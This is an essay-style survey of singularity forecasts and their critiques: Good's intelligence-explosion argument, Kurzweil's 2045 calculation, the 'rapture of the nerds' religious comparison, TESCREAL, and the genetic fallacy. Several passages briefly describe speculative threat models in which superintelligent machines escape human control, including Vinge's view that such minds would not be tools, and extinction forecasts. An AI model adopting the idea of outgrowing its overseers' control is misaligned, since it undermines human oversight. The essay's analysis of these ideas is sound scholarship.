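# Critiques of the Technological Singularity: The "Rapture of the Nerds" Objection and the Case Against Strong AI

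## What does the singularity forecast claim?

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machines smarter than people drive change too fast for people to follow or foresee. Mathematicians and computer scientists developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, science-fiction writers took it up, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide readership in 2005. Some supporters expect an end to disease and poverty, others fear human extinction, and many think either could happen. Critics have called the forecast speculation, pseudo-science and the "rapture of the nerds". The last phrase, which caught on, refers to the belief of some Christians that God will take the faithful up to heaven shortly before the end of the world.

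People who argue about the singularity often have different forecasts in mind. Most versions go back to Stanislaw Ulam, I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Kurzweil, each of whom added something the others had left out.

### From a remark to a date

The forecast's use of the word "singularity" traces back to *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician. Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living in the ways they were used to. He spends only one sentence on this, in which he gives no date or cause and does not mention intelligent machines. Later writers, including Kurzweil, quote the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of their conversation.

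The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity no longer has a finite value. For example, the result of dividing 1 by a positive number grows without limit as that number shrinks towards zero. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give an infinite density.

The statistician Good proposed a cause, and an early version of his argument appeared in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. Good inferred that most of the difficulty lies in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who could do that could probably reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. People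 could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. An "explosive" development in science would follow, far faster than any before it. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he would have bet against it.

Three years later came the version that nearly everyone quotes. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed the argument into a few lines, which come apart into these steps:

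1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.
5. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need to make.

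Good thought someone would more likely than not build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. He made the last step conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge includes this condition when he quotes the passage, but Kurzweil ends his quotation just before it.

The third step needs more support, because being better than people at design does not obviously mean being able to improve on oneself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied an argument for it 45 years later in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that if people designed the first such machine, then designing it is within human ability, so a machine that designs better than any person can produce something more intelligent than itself. Chalmers also split the argument into three premises, each of which a critic can attack separately: there will be machines at least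 as intelligent as an average person, these will lead to machines more intelligent than any person, and those will lead to superintelligence. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Chalmers sets the difference as at least as large as that between the most intelligent human and a mouse.

The steps in Good's argument do not determine how large each improvement will be or how long it will take. They also depend on the assumption that the intelligence of machines and people can be compared, which Chalmers grants for the sake of argument and others dispute.

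Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made the explosion into a historical event and gave it the name it has kept. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, told a symposium sponsored by NASA that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He would be surprised, he added, if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes by which it might happen:

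- Engineers may build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, may "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between computers and their users may become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the human intellect.

The biological route is the only one that doesn't depend on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates largely on how steadily hardware had improved over the preceding decades. He thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building artificial intelligence from scratch, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

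Vinge mostly added to Good's argument an account of the consequences. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such trials at much higher speeds would differ from us roughly as we differ from animals, so nobody can say what they would do. Science-fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate. Vinge also did not expect the docile machine that Good described. He thought such a mind would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that laws could prevent it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else develops the technology first.

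### Kurzweil's curve

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil's evidence is a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that evolution, first biological and then technological, speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He sees Moore's law as one part of this much longer curve. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip (and roughly the computing power that a dollar buys) doubles every year and a half to two years. Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of technical innovation doubles every decade. If so, the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

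Kurzweil bases the date of 2045 on a calculation that AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed from scattered pages of the book. Some of the inputs also appear in Kurzweil's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. He estimates that a working simulation of all the regions of one human brain needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A simulation that followed every connection between neurons in detail would need about a thousand times more. Using the first estimate and a round figure of ten billion people, he puts the capacity of all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. Since a trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, each year's new machines would add 10²⁶ calculations per second, matching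 all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, when Kurzweil expects the singularity, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a single year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

AI Impacts saw no reason to set the threshold at a billion times. Adding enough computing power each year to match the whole human race, as forecast for the early 2030s, already sounds disruptive enough. The calculation also covers only hardware, which Kurzweil himself calls necessary but not sufficient. In Edge's *The Singularity* he called the software the more controversial part. He argued that brain scanning is also improving exponentially, so researchers would have software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of that decade, meaning that a judge could not tell its answers from a person's.

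Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor rather than in the mathematical sense, and he acknowledges that an exponential curve gets very steep but never reaches infinity at any date. His sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), keeps the date of about 2045 and uses the metaphor for our inability to grasp so radical a shift with our current intelligence. He expects that inability to pass because people will merge with their machines and keep up. He also describes the medicine, warfare and sex life of the post-human world, which Vinge thought was impossible to predict.

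### One word for several forecasts

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who spent several years collecting arguments for and against the singularity, looked for what the various accounts share and settled on three components in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016). Acceleration is increasingly fast growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point in history after which the old ways of understanding events fail, much as an observer outside a black hole cannot see past its edge. Superintelligence is the arrival of minds so far above ours that ordinary measures of intelligence lose their meaning.

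Eden holds that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century contains acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The older texts fit this description less neatly. Ulam's sentence includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence. Vinge noticed this, observing that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman minds essential. In Good's argument, superintelligence comes first and causes the acceleration. For Kurzweil, acceleration has been going on since the origin of life and produces superintelligence along the way, and it is mainly people who have not upgraded themselves who would perceive a discontinuity. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses as a critic, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because the next step need not be more important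 than earlier ones on the scale of cosmic history.

The ambiguity remains in 2026. In July, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that "we are now in the singularity", while describing one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. This is a claim about acceleration, and someone can accept it while denying that history has reached a break of the kind Vinge described.

Eden also distinguishes a singularity of artificial intelligence from one of enhanced human beings. Writers tend to treat the first as a threat and the second as salvation, so a reader who confuses the two will think writers are describing the same event as both. Vinge considered both kinds and was uneasy about each. One of his early readers said that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

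### Four claims that can come apart

For judging objections, a different division is more useful than Eden's. The full forecast joins four claims.

One claim of the forecast is that people can build human-level AI, meaning a machine that does people's intellectual work about as well as they do, whatever is going on inside it.

**Soon.** Such machines will arrive within a few decades of the forecast. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all committed themselves to dates.

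**Explosive.** Once they exist, the machines will improve themselves or their successors in a runaway series.

**Transformative.** The world will then change beyond recognition, in a short time.

Both supporters and careful opponents tend to present these claims as a package. Thorstad (2024), a philosopher who argues against the singularity hypothesis, describes it as a rapid acceleration of machine intelligence that leads to an explosion and then to a fundamental discontinuity in human history. But a person can consistently accept some of the claims and reject others. Chalmers thought human-level machines were possible, but said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see one within three decades. He gave better than even odds that one would exist before 2100. In *The Singularity* (2012), an essay on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher put the chance that machines will some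 day exceed human intelligence at about three in four, but declined to estimate the chance of an explosion. He thought many of the consequences people hope for or fear would follow from smarter machines even without an explosion.

Danaher also distinguishes intelligence from power, the capacity to act in the world. A brilliant machine might have no means of acting, in which case an intelligence explosion would leave most of the world unchanged. Not every claim depends on the one before it. Ulam's remark, for example, is about transformation and does not require thinking machines.

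The main objections aim at different parts of the package:

| Objection | Claim it attacks |
|---|---|
| Human thought is not computation, or not the kind a computer can perform | Possible |
| A computer manipulates symbols without understanding them | Possible, if "human-level" includes having a mind |
| Software improves far more slowly than hardware and breaks too easily | Soon; also explosive |
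| Understanding the mind gets harder the further science goes | Soon |
| People want useful tools and have little reason to build machines with wills of their own | Soon |
| Each improvement in intelligence is harder to find than the last | Explosive |
| Experiments, factories and institutions set the pace of change, however clever the software | Transformative |
| The forecast is a religious hope in technical language | None directly; it questions people's reasons for believing the package |

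An objection can refute one claim without refuting the others. Showing that human-level machines are a century away, for example, would refute Kurzweil's timetable but not Good's five steps.

### Strong AI, uploading and take-off

"Strong AI" has two meanings in these disputes, which causes confusion. The philosopher John Searle introduced the term in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind, meaning that it understands and believes things rather than only imitating someone who does. Many later writers use it for human-level AI, which is a claim about what a machine can do. Kurzweil, for example, has a section titled "Robotics: Strong AI" in his book, where the term means machines with human abilities. So a follower of Searle who says strong AI is impossible and an engineer who says it is ten years off may not disagree.

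Chalmers avoids Searle's objection to the singularity forecast by defining intelligence, for the purposes of this argument, entirely in terms of behaviour. He reasons that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any inner mental life. The objection applies again when the forecast also promises that people will live on as software.

That promise is mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer by scanning and simulating the brain. The literature discusses uploading both as evidence that human-level AI is possible and as a route to immortality. Chalmers makes the first argument. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close simulation would behave intelligently. For this argument, it does not matter whose brain is simulated or whether the simulation feels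 anything. Immortality requires much more, because the copy has to be conscious and has to be the same person as the original. Kurzweil relies on uploading for both purposes. Vinge does not list it among his four routes, though he imagines minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves.

A take-off is the passage from roughly human-level machines to far superhuman ones. A hard take-off is an intelligence explosion that takes days or months rather than years or decades. Vinge leaned towards a hard take-off. He asked what things would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, and thought it might surprise even the researchers who set it off. Kurzweil's timetable has about sixteen years between the first human-level machines and the singularity. Good's argument is compatible with either pace. Chalmers adds that machines could gain intelligence and speed separately, although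 the two processes would accelerate each other. Vinge similarly doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years of its own time, would produce a single human insight.

### What would count against it

Vinge described how the world would look if he were wrong, which forecasters seldom do. He drew this possibility from a dispute about the brain's computing power. In August 1992 the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. A minority of participants believed that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's raw power, and most expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally assume, which would make the computers of 1992 up to ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

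Vinge wrote that there might never be a singularity if that last group was right, or if Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right that machines cannot think. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would have managed to automate the design work that further improvements require. People would own very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". Vinge thought that later generations might remember the period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress. He also listed signs that a singularity was approaching, including automation taking over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster.

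This test is unusually definite, with a symptom, a cause and an approximate date. It is also narrow, because the symptom Vinge chose concerns only hardware, although he expected writing the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts. If chips kept improving for decades while nobody worked out how to make them think, his test would not detect the failure.

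## In what ways does the forecast resemble a religion?

The best-known objection to the forecast is that it resembles a story many readers know from church, in which history as we know it soon ends and those who are ready leave their bodies behind and live for ever. Novelists made the comparison as a joke, and scholars of religion later worked it out in detail. Some of the similarities are close, but they are found in particular authors' versions of the forecast, and its founders did not all promise the same things.

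### From "for nerds" to "of the nerds"

The joke reached print in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), where a character, Ellen May Ngwethu, speaks of "the Rapture for nerds", as SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* records. Ellen comes from a socialist society of thirty billion people. Its creed, the "true knowledge", combines crass self-interest with the doctrine that might makes right, as Shalizi explains in *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. She is mocking the Outwarders, who copied their minds into machines and whose descendants have rebuilt Jupiter. Uploading works in the novel, and Ellen denies only that the results are people.

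In *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) told the Extropians that "people like us are clearly the bad guys" in MacLeod's book. The Extropians were a movement whose mailing list discussed self-improving AI, uploading, space settlement and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them).

MacLeod may not have coined the phrase. In an online discussion, Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), the novelist Charles Stross said MacLeod had told him he got it from somewhere else, but Stross could not remember where. The Extropians had a similar joke. Red Herring (1999), a technology business magazine, reported that they called the strange life they expected by the 2030s "the technorapture". That was a year after MacLeod's novel, so it doesn't settle who was first. The novel remains the earliest printed use that reference works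 cite.

Within ten years, MacLeod's "rapture for nerds" had become "the rapture of the nerds". Canavan (2008) quotes an article in which Stross credits MacLeod with the later wording and complains that writers were using the singularity as "magic pixie dust". A year later, it.gen.nz's *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2009) also credited MacLeod, but read the phrase as mocking breathless enthusiasm for uploading, which is only part of the forecast. Stross and Cory Doctorow then used the phrase as the title of a novel, and the credit began to shift to them. The historian Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, traces the phrase to their book, which appeared fourteen years after MacLeod's original.

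### Two novels

Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family through a singularity. Early on, the inventor Manfred Macx takes a call in Amsterdam from an unknown party that wants to defect. The callers are spiny lobsters whose nervous systems researchers have scanned into software. Now awake and frightened, they want to get as far from human beings as they can. Manfred finds them a job running an automated factory in space, which makes them the first minds in the novel to leave the flesh and ascend into the heavens.

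In a later scene, the dead are resurrected, or seem to be. Most of the solar system has become computing hardware, and its posthuman inhabitants rebuild historical people from surviving records and send them to settlements at Saturn. The new arrivals learn from a leaflet of frequently asked questions that they are probably "resimulated", which is not the same as resurrected. According to the leaflet, their memory of dying is fabricated and they have never been alive before. Stross's version lacks the comfort of resurrection because the person who died is still dead and a stranger has the memories.

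The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci argues in *There and Back Again* that Stross's *Accelerando*, like Doctorow's earlier *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, makes uploading and the singularity seem normal and so encourages people to believe in them. Stross did not intend this, and he opens his 2011 essay *Three arguments against the singularity* by complaining that readers of the novel write to him as if he were a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". But those letters are fairly good evidence for Geraci's claim, which is about the book's effect on readers rather than Stross's intent.

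*The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) is broader comedy. It grew out of a suggestion in 2003 or 2004 that the two men write a story together, according to Stross in Locus' *Charles Stross* (2011). Late in the twenty-first century, the more restless part of humanity has uploaded itself into a cloud of machinery around the sun, which occasionally sends plans for disruptive inventions back to Earth. Juries of ordinary people decide which to allow. Huw, a Welshman who detests technology, travels to Libya to sit on one of these juries and comes away infected with some of it. In the last part Huw, by now uploaded as well, has to plead for humanity's survival before an alien authority. The three parts are titled "Jury Duty", "Appeals Court" and "Parole Board", which recasts the Last Judgment as court administration. The novel also has contemptuous terms for the flesh, such as "meatsuit" for the human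 body, which a reader's review, Seven Circumstances' *Weird and Funny* (2017), singles out.

Doctorow and Stross did not mean the title simply as an insult. In the 2012 discussion, Doctorow described the book's attitude as "measured ambivalence" and said parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they excited its promoters. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" and said going up to "AI heaven" tomorrow would be "kind of cool".

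### Seven parallels

Preachers who announce the end of the world tend to place it within their hearers' lifetimes, and Good, Vinge and Kurzweil did the same with the singularity. Early in the twentieth century, the American historian Henry Adams had already used a formula for the acceleration of progress to arrive at a date of 2025, as Stephens (2015) recounts in *The Technological Singularity*. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, has remarked that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, his predicted date. But Ulam gave no date, and Chalmers allowed more time. When the Extropians debated Vinge in 1998, in a series of posts that begins with Finney (1998), Hanson and the movement's founder, Max More, both disputed so early a date.

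The resemblance is much weaker on the idea of a chosen few. The Christian rapture takes believers and leaves everyone else behind. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, sees an equivalent in an elite with the money and access to upload their minds or leave the planet, and calls their departure the "Techno-Rapture". But this is Thelot's prediction about who would benefit, and the forecasters themselves don't promise it. Kurzweil expects the technology to become cheap enough for nearly everyone, Vinge was uneasy about a superhuman elite, and Good doesn't single out any group to be saved. In all these versions, a sceptic with enough money would benefit as much as a believer.

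The idea of release from the body comes mainly from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988) he imagined a robot surgeon that works down through a conscious patient's brain, simulating each layer in a computer and then removing it, until the skull is empty and the patient wakes up in a machine. The attractions of uploading listed on it.gen.nz include escape from a decaying body, much faster thought and the ability to be in many places at once. Kurzweil shares the hope but also looks forward to better bodies. Good's argument involves no change to the human body.

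More of these writers promise eternal life. Kurzweil does, and the political scientist Farrell (2026), in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, lists immortality and perfect health among the ambitions of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is better known for warning that AI will kill everyone. According to Red Herring, two Extropians, More and his wife, Natasha Vita-More, lamented that a friend had persuaded the psychologist Timothy Leary that dying was "still an acceptable choice". Most people in these circles are atheists, and Meghan O'Gieblyn observes in an essay carried by the Oxford Martin School that they present themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment even while they lapse into talk of "transcendence". Vinge again fits the comparison less well. He thought that immortality might become possible but doubted that it would satisfy anyone, because a mind that never grew would end up repeating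 itself, and one that did grow would have little in common with its former self.

Only a few forecasters of the singularity discuss resurrecting the dead, and Good and Vinge are not among them. Moravec speculated that superintelligent machines could reconstruct the past in enough detail to bring back its inhabitants. Kurzweil has kept his father's papers for decades in the hope of recreating him, and has had a chatbot built from them.

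Singularity writers often predict doom, but rarely a judgment that separates the good from the wicked. Vinge thought that humanity might die out, and Yudkowsky expects it to unless someone first works out how to make a superintelligence safe. Such an extinction would kill the just and the unjust alike, whereas the Last Judgment separates them. The exception is Roko's Basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment named after a user of LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded. In Greg Epstein's account, in The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, a benevolent future superintelligence could do more good the earlier it existed, so it arranges to torment forever anyone who failed to help create it, which gives people today a reason to help. The story includes both a hell and salvation by works. Critics mention it often, but it is poor evidence of what singularity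 writers believe, because Yudkowsky removed the post and rejected its conclusion.

The last parallel is an all-powerful being. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, writes that SpaceX based much of its pitch to investors in June 2026 on the coming of "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings". The adjectives are her description of what the industry means by superintelligence. Chalmers's definition, for example, falls far short of omniscience, and Good hoped for a docile servant. Kurzweil comes closest to theology, since he expects intelligence to spread until the universe wakes up. When an interviewer asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Vinge's superhuman minds resemble God in one respect, since people cannot understand them. Even this had critics among believers in the singularity. Finney asked the Extropians whether posthumans would really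 be as far beyond us as we are beyond insects.

Kurzweil therefore matches the pattern on five of the seven points, while Good matches it on one, the date. Most scholars who make the comparison have based it on the work of Moravec and Kurzweil.

### What the scholars claimed

In 2000 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, published *One Half of a Manifesto*, protesting beliefs he met among his colleagues. One was that computers would soon overwhelm every other process on Earth, including people, perhaps around 2020. Lanier called this "cybernetic eschatology". Eschatology is teaching about the end of history and what follows it. He objected less to the belief's resemblance to Christianity than to its fatalism, which he compared to the doctrines of historical destiny in some of the worst political ideologies.

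Geraci made the first systematic study of the resemblance, in a 2008 article and then a book, *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared the popular science books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses and found the same sequence in both. The writer feels out of place in the present world, expects a new and perfect one, and believes that people must receive purified bodies before they can live in it. The ancient writers were sure this would happen because they trusted God, while Moravec and Kurzweil are sure because they think evolution was already heading towards greater intelligence. Geraci's parallel is more exact than the "Rapture of the Nerds" joke because it covers the reasons for believing in the promised rewards as well as the rewards themselves, but it depends on two authors who make unusually large promises.

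Thelot's 2026 list is longer and looser. A millenarian story, in which a catastrophe leads to a perfect age, begins in a corrupt world. A prophet gives warning, suffering follows, and humanity comes close to destruction before a saving intervention opens the way to utopia. In the AI version, the suffering is mass unemployment, the threat of destruction is a superintelligence that does not share human values, and the saviour is the researcher who works out how to give it those values. Thelot has to combine several people's views to complete the sequence, taking the ending from the optimists and most of the middle from the pessimists.

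In her 2012 chapter *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot examines the promise that people can survive death as software. The forecast most clearly resembles a religion in this promise.

Selmer Bringsjord and Alexander Bringsjord, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, object to how people come to believe in the singularity, an objection that would apply even if the forecast contained no heaven. They circulated *The Singularity as Faith* in 2011 and published a full version with Paul Bello the next year. They consider events that are momentous, unseen and remote in time, using the miracles of Christianity as their model case. Someone might believe in such an event because of a deductive argument or empirical evidence. The Bringsjords find that the case for the singularity succeeds on neither basis and conclude that believers are fideists, people who rest a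 belief on faith instead of reason. They do not conclude that the singularity won't happen.

Readers on LessWrong objected to the word "fideist" in a thread called *[LINK] Charlie Stross*. A fideist thinks that faith needs no evidence, or stands above it. Most people who expect a singularity think they need evidence and have it, so if the Bringsjords are right about the arguments, these people are simply mistaken. Another reader said the Bringsjords should just give their arguments against the singularity. The objection to the word seems right. Good's steps may fail, but he offered them as reasons, and Kurzweil used his charts to appeal to data, even if he did it badly. The substance of the Bringsjords' charge then depends on whether the arguments for an intelligence explosion are any good, which a comparison with miracles cannot decide.

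### "TESCREAL"

The most quoted recent version is a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human nature, and the others range from a programme for colonising the universe to a philosophy of charitable giving. Gebru and Torres argue that these form a single "bundle" that drives the race to build human-level AI, and they trace it to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. This lineage is not religious, but Torres also describes the bundle as a "new, secular religion" whose followers build their own heaven.

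Stross discussed the resemblance to religion in a 2025 interview with AFP, twenty years after *Accelerando*. He said that TESCREAL is what results when bright, technically minded former Christians "reinvent religion". He sees Christianity as a template for religions that combine ideas from many sources, and thinks that ideas about technology have been combined in the same way. He can claim to have seen some of this happen, since he drew on the Extropians' mailing list for his novel. He remembers its members as interesting, very odd and strongly libertarian, and believes that Kurzweil "strip-mined" their conversations for his books. Stross is now writing about a far future in which people fight holy wars over who will set the rules in an upload heaven that does not yet exist.

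In Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan grants that the acronym can help outsiders who read this literature without knowing its background, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held them all. An effective altruist may well worry about advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism. The seven parallels raise the same problem, because combining the beliefs of Moravec, Yudkowsky and an anonymous forum user produces a complete religion that perhaps no one person believes.

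### Did it come from Fedorov?

In a 2011 blog post, *Federov's Rapture*, Stross also called the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov one of the "taproots" of Extropian thought. Fedorov (1829–1903) was a librarian and an Orthodox Christian. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, he believed humanity's "common task" was to physically resurrect, by scientific means, everyone who had ever died.

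In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a speech to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross (2018) traces transhumanism back to the Russian Cosmists, the school of Fedorov and his disciple Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation. Stross calls transhumanism a "warmed-over Christian heresy" whose atheist followers can't escape the history of their own civilisation, and says Roko's Basilisk reminds him of the nastier side of Presbyterianism.

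Fedorov's influence on Russian rocketry is fairly well attested. New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* describes his ideas as foundational for people who later took the Soviet Union into space, and adds that many transhumanists regard him as their founding saint. But they may have given him that status after forming their ideas, so it doesn't show that he influenced them. Stross's claim requires Fedorov's ideas to have spread from Moscow to the Californian mailing lists of the 1990s, and Stross's critics reply that nobody has shown that they did. They think two groups with similar hopes reached similar ideas independently.

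An exchange from the Extropians' own archive supports the critics. *Fedorov reference* (Russell, 2001), from February 2001, preserves a conversation in which More tries to remember the name of the Russian philosopher who advocated physical immortality in the late nineteenth century. Somebody suggests Alexander Bogdanov, a Marxist. A little later More remembers Fedorov, but isn't sure of the spelling. So More, the founder of the Extropians, had heard of Fedorov by 2001 but hadn't learned very much from him. Few English readers could have, because Fedorov's main work still has no known complete English translation, according to Turing Church's *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection, revisited*.

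Indirect influence is still possible. Ideas about leaving the Earth could have travelled from Tsiolkovsky through rocketry and science fiction to people who had never heard of Fedorov. But other ancestors require less guesswork. The 2001 exchange took place under the name of J. D. Bernal, a British physicist who wrote in 1929 about replacing the human body with machinery. *Cosmos-Politanism*, by the political theorists Bell and Taillandier, begins its history of transhumanism at the First World War. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin may be a more likely Christian ancestor than Fedorov. He thought that evolution was leading human minds, linked by a global communications network, towards an "Omega Point" that he identified with God. Stephens cites work by the philosopher Eric Steinhart arguing that much writing about the singularity is indebted to Teilhard.

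### The comparison in 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the industry was racing towards self-improving superintelligence. That week, Gilman published a conversation with Kelly, who told him, "There is something to 'the rapture of the nerds'." Kelly finds it silly to say that AI will either make us immortal or kill us all, with nothing in between. Kelly is a Christian who does not believe in earthly paradises. He expects things to get slightly better, unevenly, with new problems at each step.

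He also thinks people can recognise a singularity only afterwards. He says language was one, and nobody noticed at the time. Every point on an exponential curve looks as if it comes just before the steep rise, so believers will always think the singularity is about to happen.

Gilman also draws on Eric Voegelin, a German-American political philosopher of the mid-twentieth century. Voegelin accused Marxists and fascists of trying to "immanentize the eschaton", meaning to bring about the end of history in this world by human effort instead of waiting for God. Gilman sees the same ambition in Silicon Valley, where a small caste of initiates believes it is overseeing a technical process that will end in a last judgment of either abundance or extinction. The comparison fits some company leaders' sense of mission but is less fair to the people who raised the alarm. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment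 science at Anthropic and publicly backed Coxon, put the chance of extinction this decade above ten percent, which leaves plenty of room for outcomes between abundance and extinction.

The essayist Sam Kahn makes the accusation in its most sweeping form. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* (2026), he argues that the technology industry's real product is a vision of the end times, which it forces everyone else to accept. He relies mainly on a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on whether we live in a computer simulation. Bostrom writes that the people running a simulation would be "like gods" to those inside it, that they might reward or punish behaviour, and that an afterlife "would be a real possibility". Kahn concludes that Bostrom has moved God from the heavens into the future.

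The passage does include a judge, which most versions of the singularity lack. But Kahn presents the paper as an argument that we probably live in a simulation, while Bostrom concluded only that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations survive long enough to run such simulations, almost none that survive choose to run them, or we are almost certainly in one. The gods and the afterlife appear only in the third possibility, and the paper does not predict a singularity.

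Kahn's comparison is stronger for Elon Musk, who said in an interview that "money won't matter in 2036". Kahn likens him to a preacher who tells the congregation to give generously because the millennium is near, and points out that Musk has products to sell. Musk's remark resembles a prophecy because it predicts that the world will soon be transformed, but unlike most prophecies, it names a year in which people can check it.

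## Does a resemblance to religion count against the forecast?

A forecast can resemble a religion and still come true. The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false only by where it came from or why people believe it. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), by the philosopher of science Maarten Boudry, gives an example. When Western governments considered banning smoking in public, the tobacco industry was quick to point out that Nazi Germany had been the first country to do so. But that history doesn't affect the evidence that smoke harms bystanders.

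Some readers of Stross's essay on Fedorov thought it invited the same mistake. In the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, one argued in parody that the Enlightenment borrowed ideas from the Reformation, Martin Luther began the Reformation, and Luther hated Jews, so anyone who claims the heritage of the Enlightenment is antisemitic.

Boudry nevertheless thinks textbooks are wrong to treat all such reasoning as a fallacy. People at a Ouija board move the cup themselves, with tiny muscle movements they don't notice, but conclude from the messages it spells out that a spirit is moving it. This explanation doesn't rule out spirits, but it removes the players' reason for believing in them. So the origin of a belief matters a great deal unless there is strong independent evidence for it. Yudkowsky also takes origins seriously. In *The Genetic Fallacy* he asks what could make a belief reliable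 if not its causes. People who can't work out a chess position still trust a chess computer's move, because they know how the program searches for one.

If someone believes in the singularity because they want it to happen, their belief is not evidence for or against it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, distinguishes unreliable ways of forming beliefs from "anti-reliable" ones, which produce false beliefs much more often than true ones. A toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is unreliable, but it is still right half the time. Klement sees little reason to think wishful thinking is any less reliable than the toy.

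One common argument for the singularity is that so many clever people expect it that they must know something. A psychological explanation of why they expect it is a fair reply to that argument, but it doesn't answer Good's five steps, whose strength doesn't depend on whether anyone believes them.

### How much is the resemblance worth?

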